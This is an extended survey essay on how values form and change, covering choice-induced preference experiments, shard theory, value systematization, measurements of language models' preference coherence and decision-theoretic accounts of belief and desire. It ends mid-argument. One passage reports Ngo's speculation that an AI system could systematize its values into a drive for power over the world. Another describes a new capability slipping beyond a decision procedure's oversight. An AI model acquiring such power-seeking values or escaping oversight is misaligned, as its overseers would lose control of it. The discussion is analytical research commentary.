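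People may change their ratings of options without choosing between them. In the first of their 2021 experiments, Lee and Holyoak asked people to rate each snack overall, for pleasure and for nutrition, and analysed the answers of 50 participants. After the choices, the overall ratings had spread by 2.82 points and the pleasure ratings by 1.04. The nutrition ratings had spread by 0.56, too little to distinguish from chance. This experiment had no group that rated twice before choosing, so some of the spread may be the kind Chen and Risen described. In four further experiments, people did something other than choose, such as judging how similar two snacks were, and their ratings moved in the same general way. Lee and Holyoak conclude that actively considering the options refines people's idea of how much they like them.

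That is a more modest process than FIAT. A woman who thinks hard about a biscuit may remember that she likes ginger and rate it higher, without having asked herself what she was after. Infants are another reason to look for a simpler process. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* describes seven experiments on choice-induced preference with 189 infants too young to talk. If babies come to like what they didn't pick less, they presumably do so without constructing an account of themselves as coherent agents. FIAT could still describe something people also do when they are older, or the interpretation might be much cruder than the word suggests.

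Longer sequences of choices provide similar evidence. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from $0 to $3, and then each made 210 choices between two snacks. They chose the snack with the higher stated value only 64% of the time. Zylberberg and colleagues predicted the choices better when they raised a snack's value each time someone chose it and lowered the rejected snack's value by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18. For example, if someone chose a snack worth $1.50 over one worth $1.40, the snacks' values would become $1.68 and $1.22, widening the gap from $0.10 to $0.46.

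People's values changed within a single session. If the stated prices had just been inaccurate measures of fixed values, which the choices then helped to reveal, the order of the choices shouldn't have mattered. But when Zylberberg and colleagues ran their procedure backwards, from the last choice to the first, it fitted less well. People were also more likely to repeat a choice between the same two snacks if they met the pair again soon than if they met it much later.

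It doesn't follow that the choices changed the values. Someone who craves salt for ten minutes will choose crisps, then peanuts, then crisps again. A formula that adds 18 cents to the value of the crisps after the first choice will predict the second choice of crisps, but the craving caused both choices. Zylberberg and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They built a model in which people work out a snack's value while deciding and stay in a similar frame of mind from one decision to the next, and the model reproduced the pattern.

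### How long the changes last

Whether a shift in values persists matters a great deal for evidence about FIAT. A craving for salt is over by evening, whereas the woman who helped her neighbour still cares about him a year later.

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to imagine choosing between two jobs. One offered a short commute and a private office but a lower salary and little holiday, and the other offered the reverse. The students rated the desirability of each feature before seeing the offers, just after choosing, and a week later. Right after choosing, they rated the good features of their chosen job more highly and were more tolerant of its drawbacks. A week later, the ratings no longer differed significantly from the initial ones. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes.

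The students also rated how important salary, commute, office and holiday were to them, on a scale from 0 to 8. These ratings are closer to values than a rating of one particular cubicle is. Before the choice, the features that would count for the chosen job and those that would count against it both averaged 5.7. Just after the choice they averaged 5.9 and 4.57, a gap of 1.33. A week later they averaged 5.16 and 4.75, a gap of 0.41, which is nearly a third of the earlier one. With only 28 students, the remaining gap may be chance, but the small sample also makes it hard to be sure that the other shifts had vanished completely.

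Small changes can add up if enough of each survives. Suppose every choice in favour of something raises its value by d points, and a fraction r of the accumulated rise remains when the next such choice comes. After many choices, the total rise approaches

d / (1 − r)

With d = 2, the total levels off at 4 points if half the rise survives from one choice to the next, and at 40 points if 95% survives. A habit of helping could therefore create a strong attachment or almost none, depending on r. Simon and colleagues' results suggest that r is low for imaginary jobs. But before the final ratings, they told the students that both companies had moved out of state, so the students could no longer act on their choice. FIAT depends on people acting on the aim they have adopted and then interpreting the new actions, as someone who takes a real job does for years.

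The participants in these experiments changed their ratings of snacks slightly, but they liked snacks throughout, so none of them acquired what one would ordinarily call a new value.

### Starting from a random number

Other experiments produce much larger effects, though with a different cause. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, describe an earlier study in which they offered wine, chocolates and computer equipment to business students. They asked each student to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price, say $34 for 34, and decide whether to buy each item at that price. Then they asked for the highest price the student would pay. For a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth would pay $8.64 on average, and those in the highest fifth would pay $27.91. The researchers reminded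 the students that the numbers had nothing to do with the wine.

All the students nevertheless offered more for a better bottle than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the answers are consistent relative to an arbitrary starting point. An economist who saw only the later answers might think they expressed settled tastes. If FIAT were true, a person's values would develop in roughly this way, starting from an accident and becoming well organised.

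They then asked whether people even know if they like something. They told 146 students that their professor, Ariely, would read Walt Whitman's poems aloud for 15 minutes. Some students were asked whether they would pay $2 to attend, and others whether they would attend if paid $2. Everyone then learned that the reading would be free.

| Question that came first | Students | Answered yes | Would attend free |
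|---|---|---|---|
| Would you pay $2 to attend? | 75 | 3% | 35% |
| Would you attend if we paid you $2? | 71 | 59% | 8% |

A later version with 81 students reduced the chance that they would take the question as a hint about how good the reading would be. The professor read a sample first, and the instructions made clear that the last digit of each student's social security number decided which question they were asked. Of the students first asked about paying to attend, 49% would attend free, compared with 9% of those first asked about being paid.

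These results show how easily a first question can influence whether people want something, but they don't support self-perception in its simplest form. Almost every student in the top row refused to pay for the reading. If they had inferred their attitude from their own answers, they should have concluded that they didn't want to go, yet they were the keener group. The question itself seems to have influenced the students, by making the reading sound like a treat or a chore. Self-perception could still explain the responses in the bottom row, where students may have concluded that they would go only for the money, but it can't explain those in the top row as easily.

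Economists also disagree about how robust such effects are. Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite later papers by Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) and Maniadis and colleagues (2014) that question the findings on arbitrary prices. Ariely and colleagues deliberately chose a somewhat ambiguous experience. They accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad, and a random number would not make people pay for a plainly bad one, such as a burn.

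### Good deeds that excuse bad ones

FIAT predicts that acting for the sake of something tends to make a person care more about it. Salesmen and charities have long relied on a similar tendency, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In Benson-Tilsen's example, people are much more willing to put a large, ugly sign in their front yard if someone first asked them to display a small one with a similar message. On his reading, they notice that they have acted for the cause and conclude that it matters to them.

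Doing something good sometimes makes a person feel free to do something worse, an effect called moral licensing. For example, a man who gives to a food bank on Monday may walk past a collection for the homeless on Tuesday without feeling guilty. Benson-Tilsen lists this as contrary evidence and cites the psychologists Mullen and Monin, who discuss licensing alongside the opposite tendency, to stay consistent with one's past behaviour.

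The fixed-value model easily explains licensing. If the man has always wanted to do his fair share and no more, Monday's gift brought him closer to that goal, so he had less reason to give on Tuesday. The view that each good act strengthens the value behind it predicts that he would have been more generous on Tuesday.

Benson-Tilsen could answer that the man also interpreted his behaviour, but took Monday's gift as the act of someone who pays what he owes, not of someone who cares about hungry people. Both interpretations fit the gift, and each would lead to different behaviour on Tuesday. The hypothesis can therefore explain either outcome afterwards but can't predict which will occur, so licensing makes the lack of a criterion for choosing between interpretations a practical problem.

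An experimenter could supply the interpretation instead of waiting to see which one people choose. She might thank some donors, picked at random, for caring about hungry people, and thank the others for doing their bit. Months later, each donor would get a chance to help a hungry stranger when nobody seemed to be watching. If FIAT is right, the donors thanked for caring should help more often.

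## Forming values by reinforcement and by simplification

A toddler may run to the neighbour's dog every morning because it once licked her hand and she enjoyed it. She need not have concluded that she is the sort of person who loves dogs. In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values form through episodes like this, which don't require the self-interpretation that Benson-Tilsen describes. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary of their view from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Turner worked, describes a value as an influence on decisions that reinforcement creates and particular contexts activate. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

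### One evening with a friend

The summary gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. For a woman with nothing to do on a Friday, the episode might go as follows:

1. She thinks of visiting a friend, goes to his house and tells him a joke.
2. He smiles, and the sight of it activates her brain's reward system.
3. Her brain assigns credit for the reward to the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit him and the idea of telling the joke.
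4. Those thoughts gain strength, so they are more likely to guide her next time, including in situations that merely resemble this one.
5. After many such evenings she has a friendship shard, which inclines her towards his company whenever the circumstances call it up.

A simple rule from the general theory of reinforcement learning gives an idea of the quantities:

change in strength = learning rate × (reward − expected reward) × contribution

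Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and she gets a reward of 1 when she expected 0.2. If the decision to visit gets full credit and the joke gets half, the decision gains 0.4 and the joke 0.2. Once she expects 0.9 from an evening with him, another smile strengthens the decision by only 0.05. So her attachment grows quickly at first and then levels off.

The reward strengthens her thoughts about the friend, not thoughts about her own reward system. If Pope and Turner are right, the reward explains how she came to value his company, but she need not be aiming at it when she visits him. Someone who believes that pleasure is everyone's one fixed value would say that she visits him to get the reward.

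She will have other shards too, and different contexts activate them to different degrees. On Friday evening friendship might count for 3 and work for 1, so she goes out. On Monday morning friendship might count for 0.5 and work for 4, so she stays at her desk. A defender of fixed values could describe both choices with one utility function that scores Friday visits and Monday visits separately. But shard theory also offers a reason for the difference, since the contexts that activate a shard should resemble those in which it was reinforced. *Shard Theory*, an early overview, describes the theory as a research programme on how an agent's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it learns, and applies it to trained machines as well as people.

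Like the accounts of habit and self-interpretation, the theory has trouble with the smoker who wants to quit. Her smoking shard influences her decisions, so it counts as one of her values even though she disowns it.

It also has trouble explaining changes in values that appear in every context at once. Anna, who became a vegetarian, might have read a single book and then refused meat at home, at work and at her mother's table, although nobody had rewarded her for refusing it in any of those places. In *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. Language must be one such influence, since parents teach children that stealing is wrong without waiting for each kind of theft to come up.

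### Three rules or one

Perhaps Anna's book pointed out that her love for her cat, her anger at a man beating a horse and her unease near a slaughterhouse had something in common. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes this kind of process, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo compares this with physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity.

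Just as a physicist looking for a simpler theory has to fit the data, an agent looking for simpler values is constrained by the values and goals it already has. Ngo calls the pressure to preserve these conservatism, and he treats simplicity and conservatism as two meta-values that the agent trades off against each other. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but they give up many of them and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. In a milder case, someone with many separate objections to the ways people harm nature becomes an environmentalist. People seldom feel any urge to simplify their tastes in food in this way.

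The trade-off is easy to illustrate with a score, though Ngo gives no formula:

score = description length + w × number of old judgments overturned

Lower scores are better, and w is the weight the agent gives to conservatism. Suppose a woman has three rules: "never tell a lie", "keep all your promises" and "never hurt innocent people". Their total length, measured in words, is 12. She could replace them with "make people better off", which has a length of 4. The new rule would overturn three of her old judgments, because she would now approve of a comforting lie, of breaking a promise to a dead man, and of injuring one bystander to save five. Assume that she has made 20 moral judgments, and that having no rules would overturn all of them.

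| Values | Length | Judgments overturned | Score if w = 2 | Score if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| One rule | 4 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| No rules | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

She adopts the single rule at a weight of 2 and keeps all three at a weight of 4, switching at 8/3, or about 2.7. The last row is relevant to a complaint from a commenter on the essay that the simplest values are no values at all. An agent that cared only about simplicity would end up with no values, but in this example any weight above about 0.24 prevents this.

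Counting words is a crude measure of a value's simplicity, because a short phrase like "better off" can stand for a complicated idea. Ngo thinks that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. "Do what God wants" is short, but it would be a bizarre value for someone who doesn't believe in any god. So two women with the same three rules and the same w could settle on different replacements if they understand the world differently.

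Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. In his example, an AI system values acquiring resources, and developers train it in settings where money is the only resource. Acquiring money would then earn as much reward as acquiring resources. If money is also the simpler value to represent, the broader value may disappear during training. Something similar may happen to people who begin by wanting to do good in general and come to care mostly about one cause.

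Ngo is mainly concerned with AI systems. He expects training to give them some values that people would approve of, such as honesty, and others that people would approve of only in certain contexts, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools. A system might systematize the second kind into a value for gaining power over the world. It might also systematize human morality and cooperation with other AI systems into benevolence towards all agents, so the process need not be harmful. Ngo finds possible sources of both pressures in how developers train neural networks. Training changes a network in small steps, which favours keeping what the network already has, but it also tends to find simple solutions that work in new cases. He agrees that all this is speculative, and he suspects that AI systems will simplify their values less than people do because they have more room to store complicated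 ones.

### Why trade several values for one?

One commenter on *Value systematization* thinks that someone who values three things for their own sake wouldn't exchange them for a fourth, however neatly it summarises them. For example, a woman who cares about Alice and Bob might begin to make plans on a national scale. She can't track how every policy affects two people, so she works to improve the economy, which on average makes them better off. The commenter would score these larger-scale outcomes by averaging her old utilities, much as de Blanc's procedure does. But she still values the economy only instrumentally, and in a conflict she would choose Alice and Bob. The commenter thinks people come to value such things for their own sake because they forget why they started pursuing them.

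Ngo accepts that forgetting plays a part, but thinks it matters more that broad values make the older ones better defined. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their surroundings. His theory summarised this idea and also changed what people meant by it. Similarly, someone who values honesty and kindness may have no settled view on what counts as lying, or on what to do when the two conflict, until she has a more general value to guide her.

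The commenter then offers a simpler case, a person who wants one particular gear to turn once a minute, and argues that learning what the gear does in the machine gives him no reason to want anything else. Ngo answers that even this value can be unclear. If the gear repairs itself by replacing its atoms, there may be no sharp line between this gear and another, whereas "the gear that drives the piston" picks out something definite. The commenter thinks a person who switches to that description has discovered what he valued rather than changed it. This is the same dispute over latent values that arose in the example of children, and the simpler case does not make it easier to settle.

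The two explanations make different predictions about the woman who works on the economy. If she has only forgotten why she cares about it, reminding her of Alice and Bob should restore her special concern for them. If she has systematized her values, she may remember her original reason and still think Alice and Bob matter no more than anyone else.

The scoring example leaves out the benefit that Ngo considers most important, because it ignores cases in which the three rules give no answer. If there are five such cases and each unanswered case adds one point, the three rules score 17. The single rule scores 16, even with a weight of 4, provided it answers all five. An agent that strongly prefers to keep its old judgments might still simplify its values to have an answer when those values conflict.

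Another commenter asks why having no answer in advance is a problem. When values conflict, people usually follow whichever feels stronger at that moment. Ngo had argued that highly capable minds would probably find and correct the parts of their thinking that don't make sense, but it isn't clear that deciding case by case is one of them. A third participant points out that each decision can also become an exception to a rule, as when a chess player's principles grow more numerous and more finely graded with experience. Adding exceptions fills the gaps by making the description of the agent's values longer. This would suit an agent with plenty of memory, which fits Ngo's suspicion that AI systems will simplify less than people.

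People may also simplify their values for reasons unrelated to gaps or conflicts. The commenter who defends following the stronger feeling suggests that a short list of values is easier to reason with explicitly and to show off to one's community, and that philosophers gain status by finding simple theories that fit many intuitions. An AI system might have none of these social motives.

There is also some doubt about whether utilitarians have done what Ngo describes. One participant suspects that in many avowed utilitarians a somewhat confused verbal part is in conflict with the rest of the person, and sometimes suppresses it. Another adds that a simple rule only describes someone's values, and that a person who follows the rule against those values will feel bad. Ngo had already observed that some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, and that a theory in which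 everyone simplifies all the time can't account for this. But these people might differ mainly in what they profess. It would help to know whether avowed utilitarians follow their principle when doing so requires a large sacrifice and nobody else will know. Feeling bad afterwards wouldn't prove that they had acted against their values, since people also feel bad about breaking habits they are glad to lose.

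### What training does to a language model's preferences

Researchers can watch something like this happen in large language models, because they can save copies of a model at each stage of its training. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and after that on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable. This last stage, called preference optimisation, is the closest of the three to rewarding a person for some of her actions and not for others.

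The order of the training stages matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on examples largely set the positions models took on value-laden questions, and that preference optimisation with the usual data then changed those positions little or not at all, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values, so training had no difference to strengthen. When the researchers built pairs of answers whose values differed sharply, preference optimisation did override the positions set by fine-tuning. These results fit the idea that reinforcement strengthens only what distinguishes rewarded behaviour from unrewarded behaviour.

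*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a more artificial experiment, which used preference optimisation to train 50 models, each to pick one favoured word over three or four random alternatives. The researchers had already found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to track how well things were going. Before training, the favoured word produced the strongest signal along this direction in 21% of trials, about what chance would give. After training, it did so in 36.2%, so another word still produced the strongest signal in nearly two thirds of trials. The signal also rose when the favoured word appeared in ordinary sentences, although the training had rewarded only choices between words.

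*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compared four successive versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The researchers altered the model's internal activity along a direction associated with good and bad states, and measured how much this affected its choices. The effect grew markedly during preference optimisation, though the direction itself was nearly the same in all four versions. The model seems to have already represented good and bad before this stage, and preference optimisation seems to have given that representation more influence over its choices. However, one model is a narrow basis for a theory, and altering activity from outside may not reproduce what happens when the model runs normally.

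### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

In a much-discussed study, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's choices fit together. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and gave 23 models pairs of them with the instruction to answer only "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

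P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts its argument into a probability by means of the bell curve. If x averages 1 and y averages 0, and both have a spread of 1, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its preferences would form a circle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the probability of a circle was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

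Even if that is right, it is not yet evidence of systematization. A ranking of 500 outcomes can be free of circles and still have no description shorter than the full list. The study also compared models of different sizes, whereas Ngo's hypothesis is about how one agent's values change. Testing it would require finding a model whose answers match the three rules early in training and later match the single rule, even in cases where the single rule contradicts the three.

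Later experiments cast doubt on the coherence itself, first by removing the requirement to choose between two options. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer that they preferred both equally or that it depended. When researchers asked directly for their preferences, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% in one model to 100% in another. A model that has to pick A or B automatically satisfies completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, just as people do if preferences are only summaries of choices.

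The order of the options has a large effect too. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that rewording the instructions left most results unchanged, but reordering multiple-choice options substantially altered the choices of all six models it tested. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over both orders. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, argue that the coherence found this way can be a product of the averaging.

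Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. The stories came in six levels of severity and the options in two orders, making 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles agreed with the model's more probable answer for every pair. Each of those answers had a probability of at least 0.9 in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way a ranking failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking.

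An example with three options is enough to show how this can happen. In these invented results, each number is the probability that the model judges the first option to be worse.

| Pair | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B or C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A or C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first order, the model's judgments form a circle: A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. In the second order, the circle runs in the opposite direction. The averages rank A worst, then B, then C, although the model's answers did not match that ranking in either order.

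These results don't show that the models' answers are random. If the models had tossed a coin for each of the 21 pairs, only about one set of answers in 416 would fit a ranking, but 36 of 60 did. Some of this consistency could come from a bias towards the option in a certain position, which can produce a ranking that reverses when the options are swapped. But all four consistent averages put physical harm first and disloyalty last, and position bias is unlikely to produce that result in four different models. The models seem to share a tendency that is too weak to decide most individual cases. Wasson and colleagues also took each answer from the first word the model would produce, before it could reason.

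Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence by varying the outcomes. They took 100 statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. In an invented example, a weaker version might say that a rare bird survives only in zoos, and a stronger one that it thrives across its old range. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers the stronger versions should choose them at least as often as the weaker ones against any given statement.

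When the models compared two rungs directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. But against the unrelated statements, only 59.5% of the ladders went from bottom to top without a dip. Nor did coherence rise steadily with size. Among the versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were as follows:

| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
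| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before it answered helped more than making it larger. This fits Ngo's suggestion that a model's own thinking might systematize its values, though reasoning longer could also just remove careless errors. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

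Their measure also has a weakness in the other direction, because a model whose choices stay the same from rung to rung never registers a dip. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices hardly changed between rungs, and only 58% of its comparisons showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, whose ladders were among the most likely to dip, showed such a trend in 86.1%. A model can therefore score well partly by ignoring differences that a coherent agent would care about. The same problem affects the most striking evidence about training, GLM-4.5's rise from 10.1% after learning only to predict text to 79.5% in its finished form. Ajayi and colleagues calculated the first figure from exact probabilities, where tiny dips count as failures, and the second from repeated choices, where ties are common and don't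 count as failures.

If shard theory describes these models, their preferences should also vary with what they are doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, which answered each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as how interesting their cultures are. Changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37% of the 300 comparisons between two tasks, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

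In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used, models kept ranking the same general kinds of outcome above others from task to task, but the rates at which they would exchange one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A shift of the median size would change that ten to about 25 or about four.

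Trhlik and colleagues infer that such numbers describe a model in a particular context, not the model alone. Pope and Turner think of people's values the same way, but the experiment can't confirm that reinforcement made the models' values depend on context. A journalist with perfectly stable values would also choose differently for a newspaper than for a comic video, because she would consider what suits the audience. To learn the journalist's own values, someone would have to find choices that involved no audience. It is hard to say what those choices would be for a language model, which learned from text that people wrote for one another.

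## Whether values can be separated from beliefs and the rest of the mind

Anyone who looks for the journalist's own values, apart from what she knows about newspapers and their readers, must assume that her values can be separated from her knowledge. The fixed-value model separates them from the start by putting probabilities in one function and utilities in another. Ammann doubts that real agents are divided this way. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, she suggests that "values and beliefs are the same type" of thing, two aspects of a single structure.

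### One structure with two directions of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire aims to make the world match it. In Elizabeth Anscombe's well-known example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists could contain exactly the same words. But if both include butter and the man has picked up margarine, he should change what is in the basket, while the detective should correct their own list.

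Ammann still distinguishes beliefs from values, but as ways an agent relates to its surroundings rather than as two kinds of object in the mind. On her view, an agent has a structure, which includes its body, and this structure produces actions by interacting with the surroundings. The relation is more like a belief when the structure tends to adjust to the surroundings, and more like a value when the surroundings tend to adjust to the structure.

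In a bacterium that swims towards sugar, the same chemistry tracks the sugar and keeps the bacterium swimming, so nobody could remove its "belief" that there is more sugar ahead and leave its "desire" for sugar in place. A thermostat, by contrast, has a separate thermometer and dial, so turning the dial changes the target temperature without affecting the thermometer. Ammann is right about people to the extent that their beliefs and values are intertwined like the bacterium's.

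People and animals sometimes have desires that are separate from their beliefs, much as a thermostat's setting is separate from its temperature reading. A man who has eaten too many chocolates still knows there are more in the box, but he no longer wants them. Psychologists found something similar in rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate that food away from the lever. Rats with little training then pressed the lever less, even when no food came out to remind them of the illness, so they could combine what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. Rats with much more training tended to go on pressing. A single habit seems to have replaced their separate belief and desire, so the two can be separate or merged in the same kind of animal.

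Bagiński agrees with Ammann that beliefs and values are aspects of one thing, but he thinks it still makes sense to separate them in a less detailed description. Someone who learns that a shop has run out of tea can't buy it there, but doesn't reconsider how much they like tea. A visit to a slaughterhouse might lead Anna to reconsider how much animals matter. Bagiński suggests that an observation like this changes both aspects, but the value aspect more. He doesn't say how to compare the sizes of the two changes, which would require a common scale for beliefs and values.

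Even a complete list of someone's preferences may not settle where her beliefs end and her values begin. In the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, an agent ranks propositions, which are claims that may be true or false, by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each would be if it were true. Suppose two women are planning a picnic, with these invented numbers:

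| Weather | First woman's probability | First woman's desirability | Second woman's probability | Second woman's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Cloud | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rain | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

If they hear only that it won't be cloudy, the first woman gives sun and rain a probability of one half each, and her average is 0. The second gives sun three quarters and rain one quarter, and her average is also 0. So each would find this news as welcome as the news that it will be cloudy. They also rank every other piece of news about the weather the same way, although the second woman expects better weather and hates rain more.

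*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) points out that in Jeffrey's theory many pairs of probability and value functions represent the same agent equally well. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats this as a formal version of the familiar problem that behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone believes and wants, and looks for a solution in the agent's attitudes to conditional information. The two women may still have beliefs that are separate from their values, since we could ask each of them how likely she thinks rain is.

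### Friendship and blueberries

In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, again writing as tsvibt, argues that human values are "diasystemic", meaning that each one extends across the mind and consists of aspects of many other things in it. He argues that it is a mistake to look for a value in any one part of the mind.

Benson-Tilsen's main example is friendship. A woman notices her friend more readily than an acquaintance in a crowded street. She does some of the things she is good at better with him, so she misses him when she does them. These habits of attention and skill can even repair the friendship. If the two have drifted apart, seeing him reminds her that she cares, and she crosses the road to talk to him. Benson-Tilsen asks what would remain of the friendship if she lost everything she knew about her friend. She might still feel a moment of warmth on seeing him, but it would probably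 fade, because nothing would lead her back to the things they used to do together. He allows that a whole friendship could regrow from a single feeling, but says that people don't usually work that way, except when they fall in love.

Affection can survive some loss of memory. People with severe amnesia sometimes greet their spouse with delight even though they can't remember that morning. But they still recognise their spouse, so these cases don't show that affection could survive the loss of everything they knew.

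Benson-Tilsen also asks where in his mind he values blueberries. The circuits that control his hands when he picks them have adapted to the shape of his hands. His visual system has learned to bring blueberries to his attention, and his memory keeps track of where the nearest ones are. He argues that these parts do more than serve some deeper desire, because he can't value blueberries without being able to refer to them, and he learned what they are by looking at them and handling them. Different hands would have worked as well, but something had to do what his hands did.

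This shows that he needed hands, or a substitute, to acquire the value, but they may not be part of it now. If he lost the use of his hands, he would presumably like blueberries just as much. He could reply that his eyes and memory would still pick out blueberries. But then no particular part is essential, and the value depends on having enough parts that can do the job. A person's visual system also contributes to thousands of other values, so including it in each one does little to explain how one value differs from another.

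Benson-Tilsen thinks the examples establish only that human values are at present spread out in this way. He leaves open whether the values of every possible mind must be, and he grants that a mind with a cleaner design might keep its values apart from its abilities. But he suspects otherwise, because every value has to refer to something. Referring to blueberries, for example, means being able to find out what they really are, including facts nobody has discovered yet. So an agent can't settle in advance how a value will connect with everything it might learn. However, he also describes a value that is open to new discoveries but isn't spread through the mind.

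### A parliament that has to keep up

Benson-Tilsen calls a commitment to parliamentary government a process value, which is a meta-value about which procedure to use in making decisions or in changing oneself. Someone with this commitment wants certain rules to determine who may speak and how disputes end, but the commitment doesn't determine what she thinks the budget should be. He compares it to a table, which touches everything that rests on it without becoming part of those things.

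A process value is hard to write as a utility function. We could construct one that fits everything a parliament decides, but only after the decisions are made, as with the function over whole histories. Benson-Tilsen thinks we might have to simulate the debates in full to construct it in advance. We would also need the vocabulary that future members will use to describe their choices, and that vocabulary may not exist yet.

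He argues that a process value can last only if it stays open to whatever the mind discovers. Suppose someone invents a technology that gives its owners great power, and the members of parliament don't understand it. They still decide every question brought before them, so they notice nothing wrong. But the people who do understand the technology can use it to pursue their own aims. They have no reason to let parliament decide how they use it, and eventually they can ignore parliament. The same could happen within one mind if it developed a new way of thinking that served some of its values but that its old decision procedure couldn't assess.

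Banning the discovery wouldn't avoid the problem. If the discovery is a way of thinking rather than a machine, its users may hide it, so the people enforcing the ban need to understand it well enough to recognise it.

The argument is convincing for discoveries that shift power, but parliaments have survived many inventions that few of their members could explain. They hire experts and pass laws about effects they can see, such as explosions or unemployment. So a procedure may need only enough understanding to detect a loss of control and find its cause. This condition is weaker than Benson-Tilsen's but still demanding, especially if a new way of thinking affects the experts' own judgment.

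His argument is also a problem for the view that a fixed meta-value governs all other changes in what an agent values. If the meta-value is "decide by parliament", the parliament may admit new kinds of voters, evidence and argument as its country changes. After two centuries, members could say that they had kept the same value throughout, or that each reform had replaced it with a slightly different one. The wording of the meta-value doesn't determine which description is correct.

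Benson-Tilsen thinks that values people form by interpreting themselves, as on the FIAT hypothesis, will usually be spread across the mind. He imagines someone who concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing. She already used her voice for talking, and the new value gives a purpose to one aspect of it, its sound as an instrument. She could interpret any of her other abilities in the same way, and would do so in light of the rest of her life, so values formed like this connect parts of her mind that had little to do with each other.

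### Could wanting something be believing that it is good?

The simplest way for beliefs and values to be inseparable would be for desires to be a kind of belief. In *Desire as belief*, David Lewis (1988) argued against one version of this idea, on which a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He was defending a view that goes back to Hume, on which only desires move us to act and beliefs tell us how to satisfy them.

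Lewis turned this into an equation. Take any proposition A, and let G be the proposition that A is good. V(A) is A's desirability in Jeffrey's theory, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(G) is the probability the person gives to G. The desire-as-belief thesis is then

V(A) = P(G)

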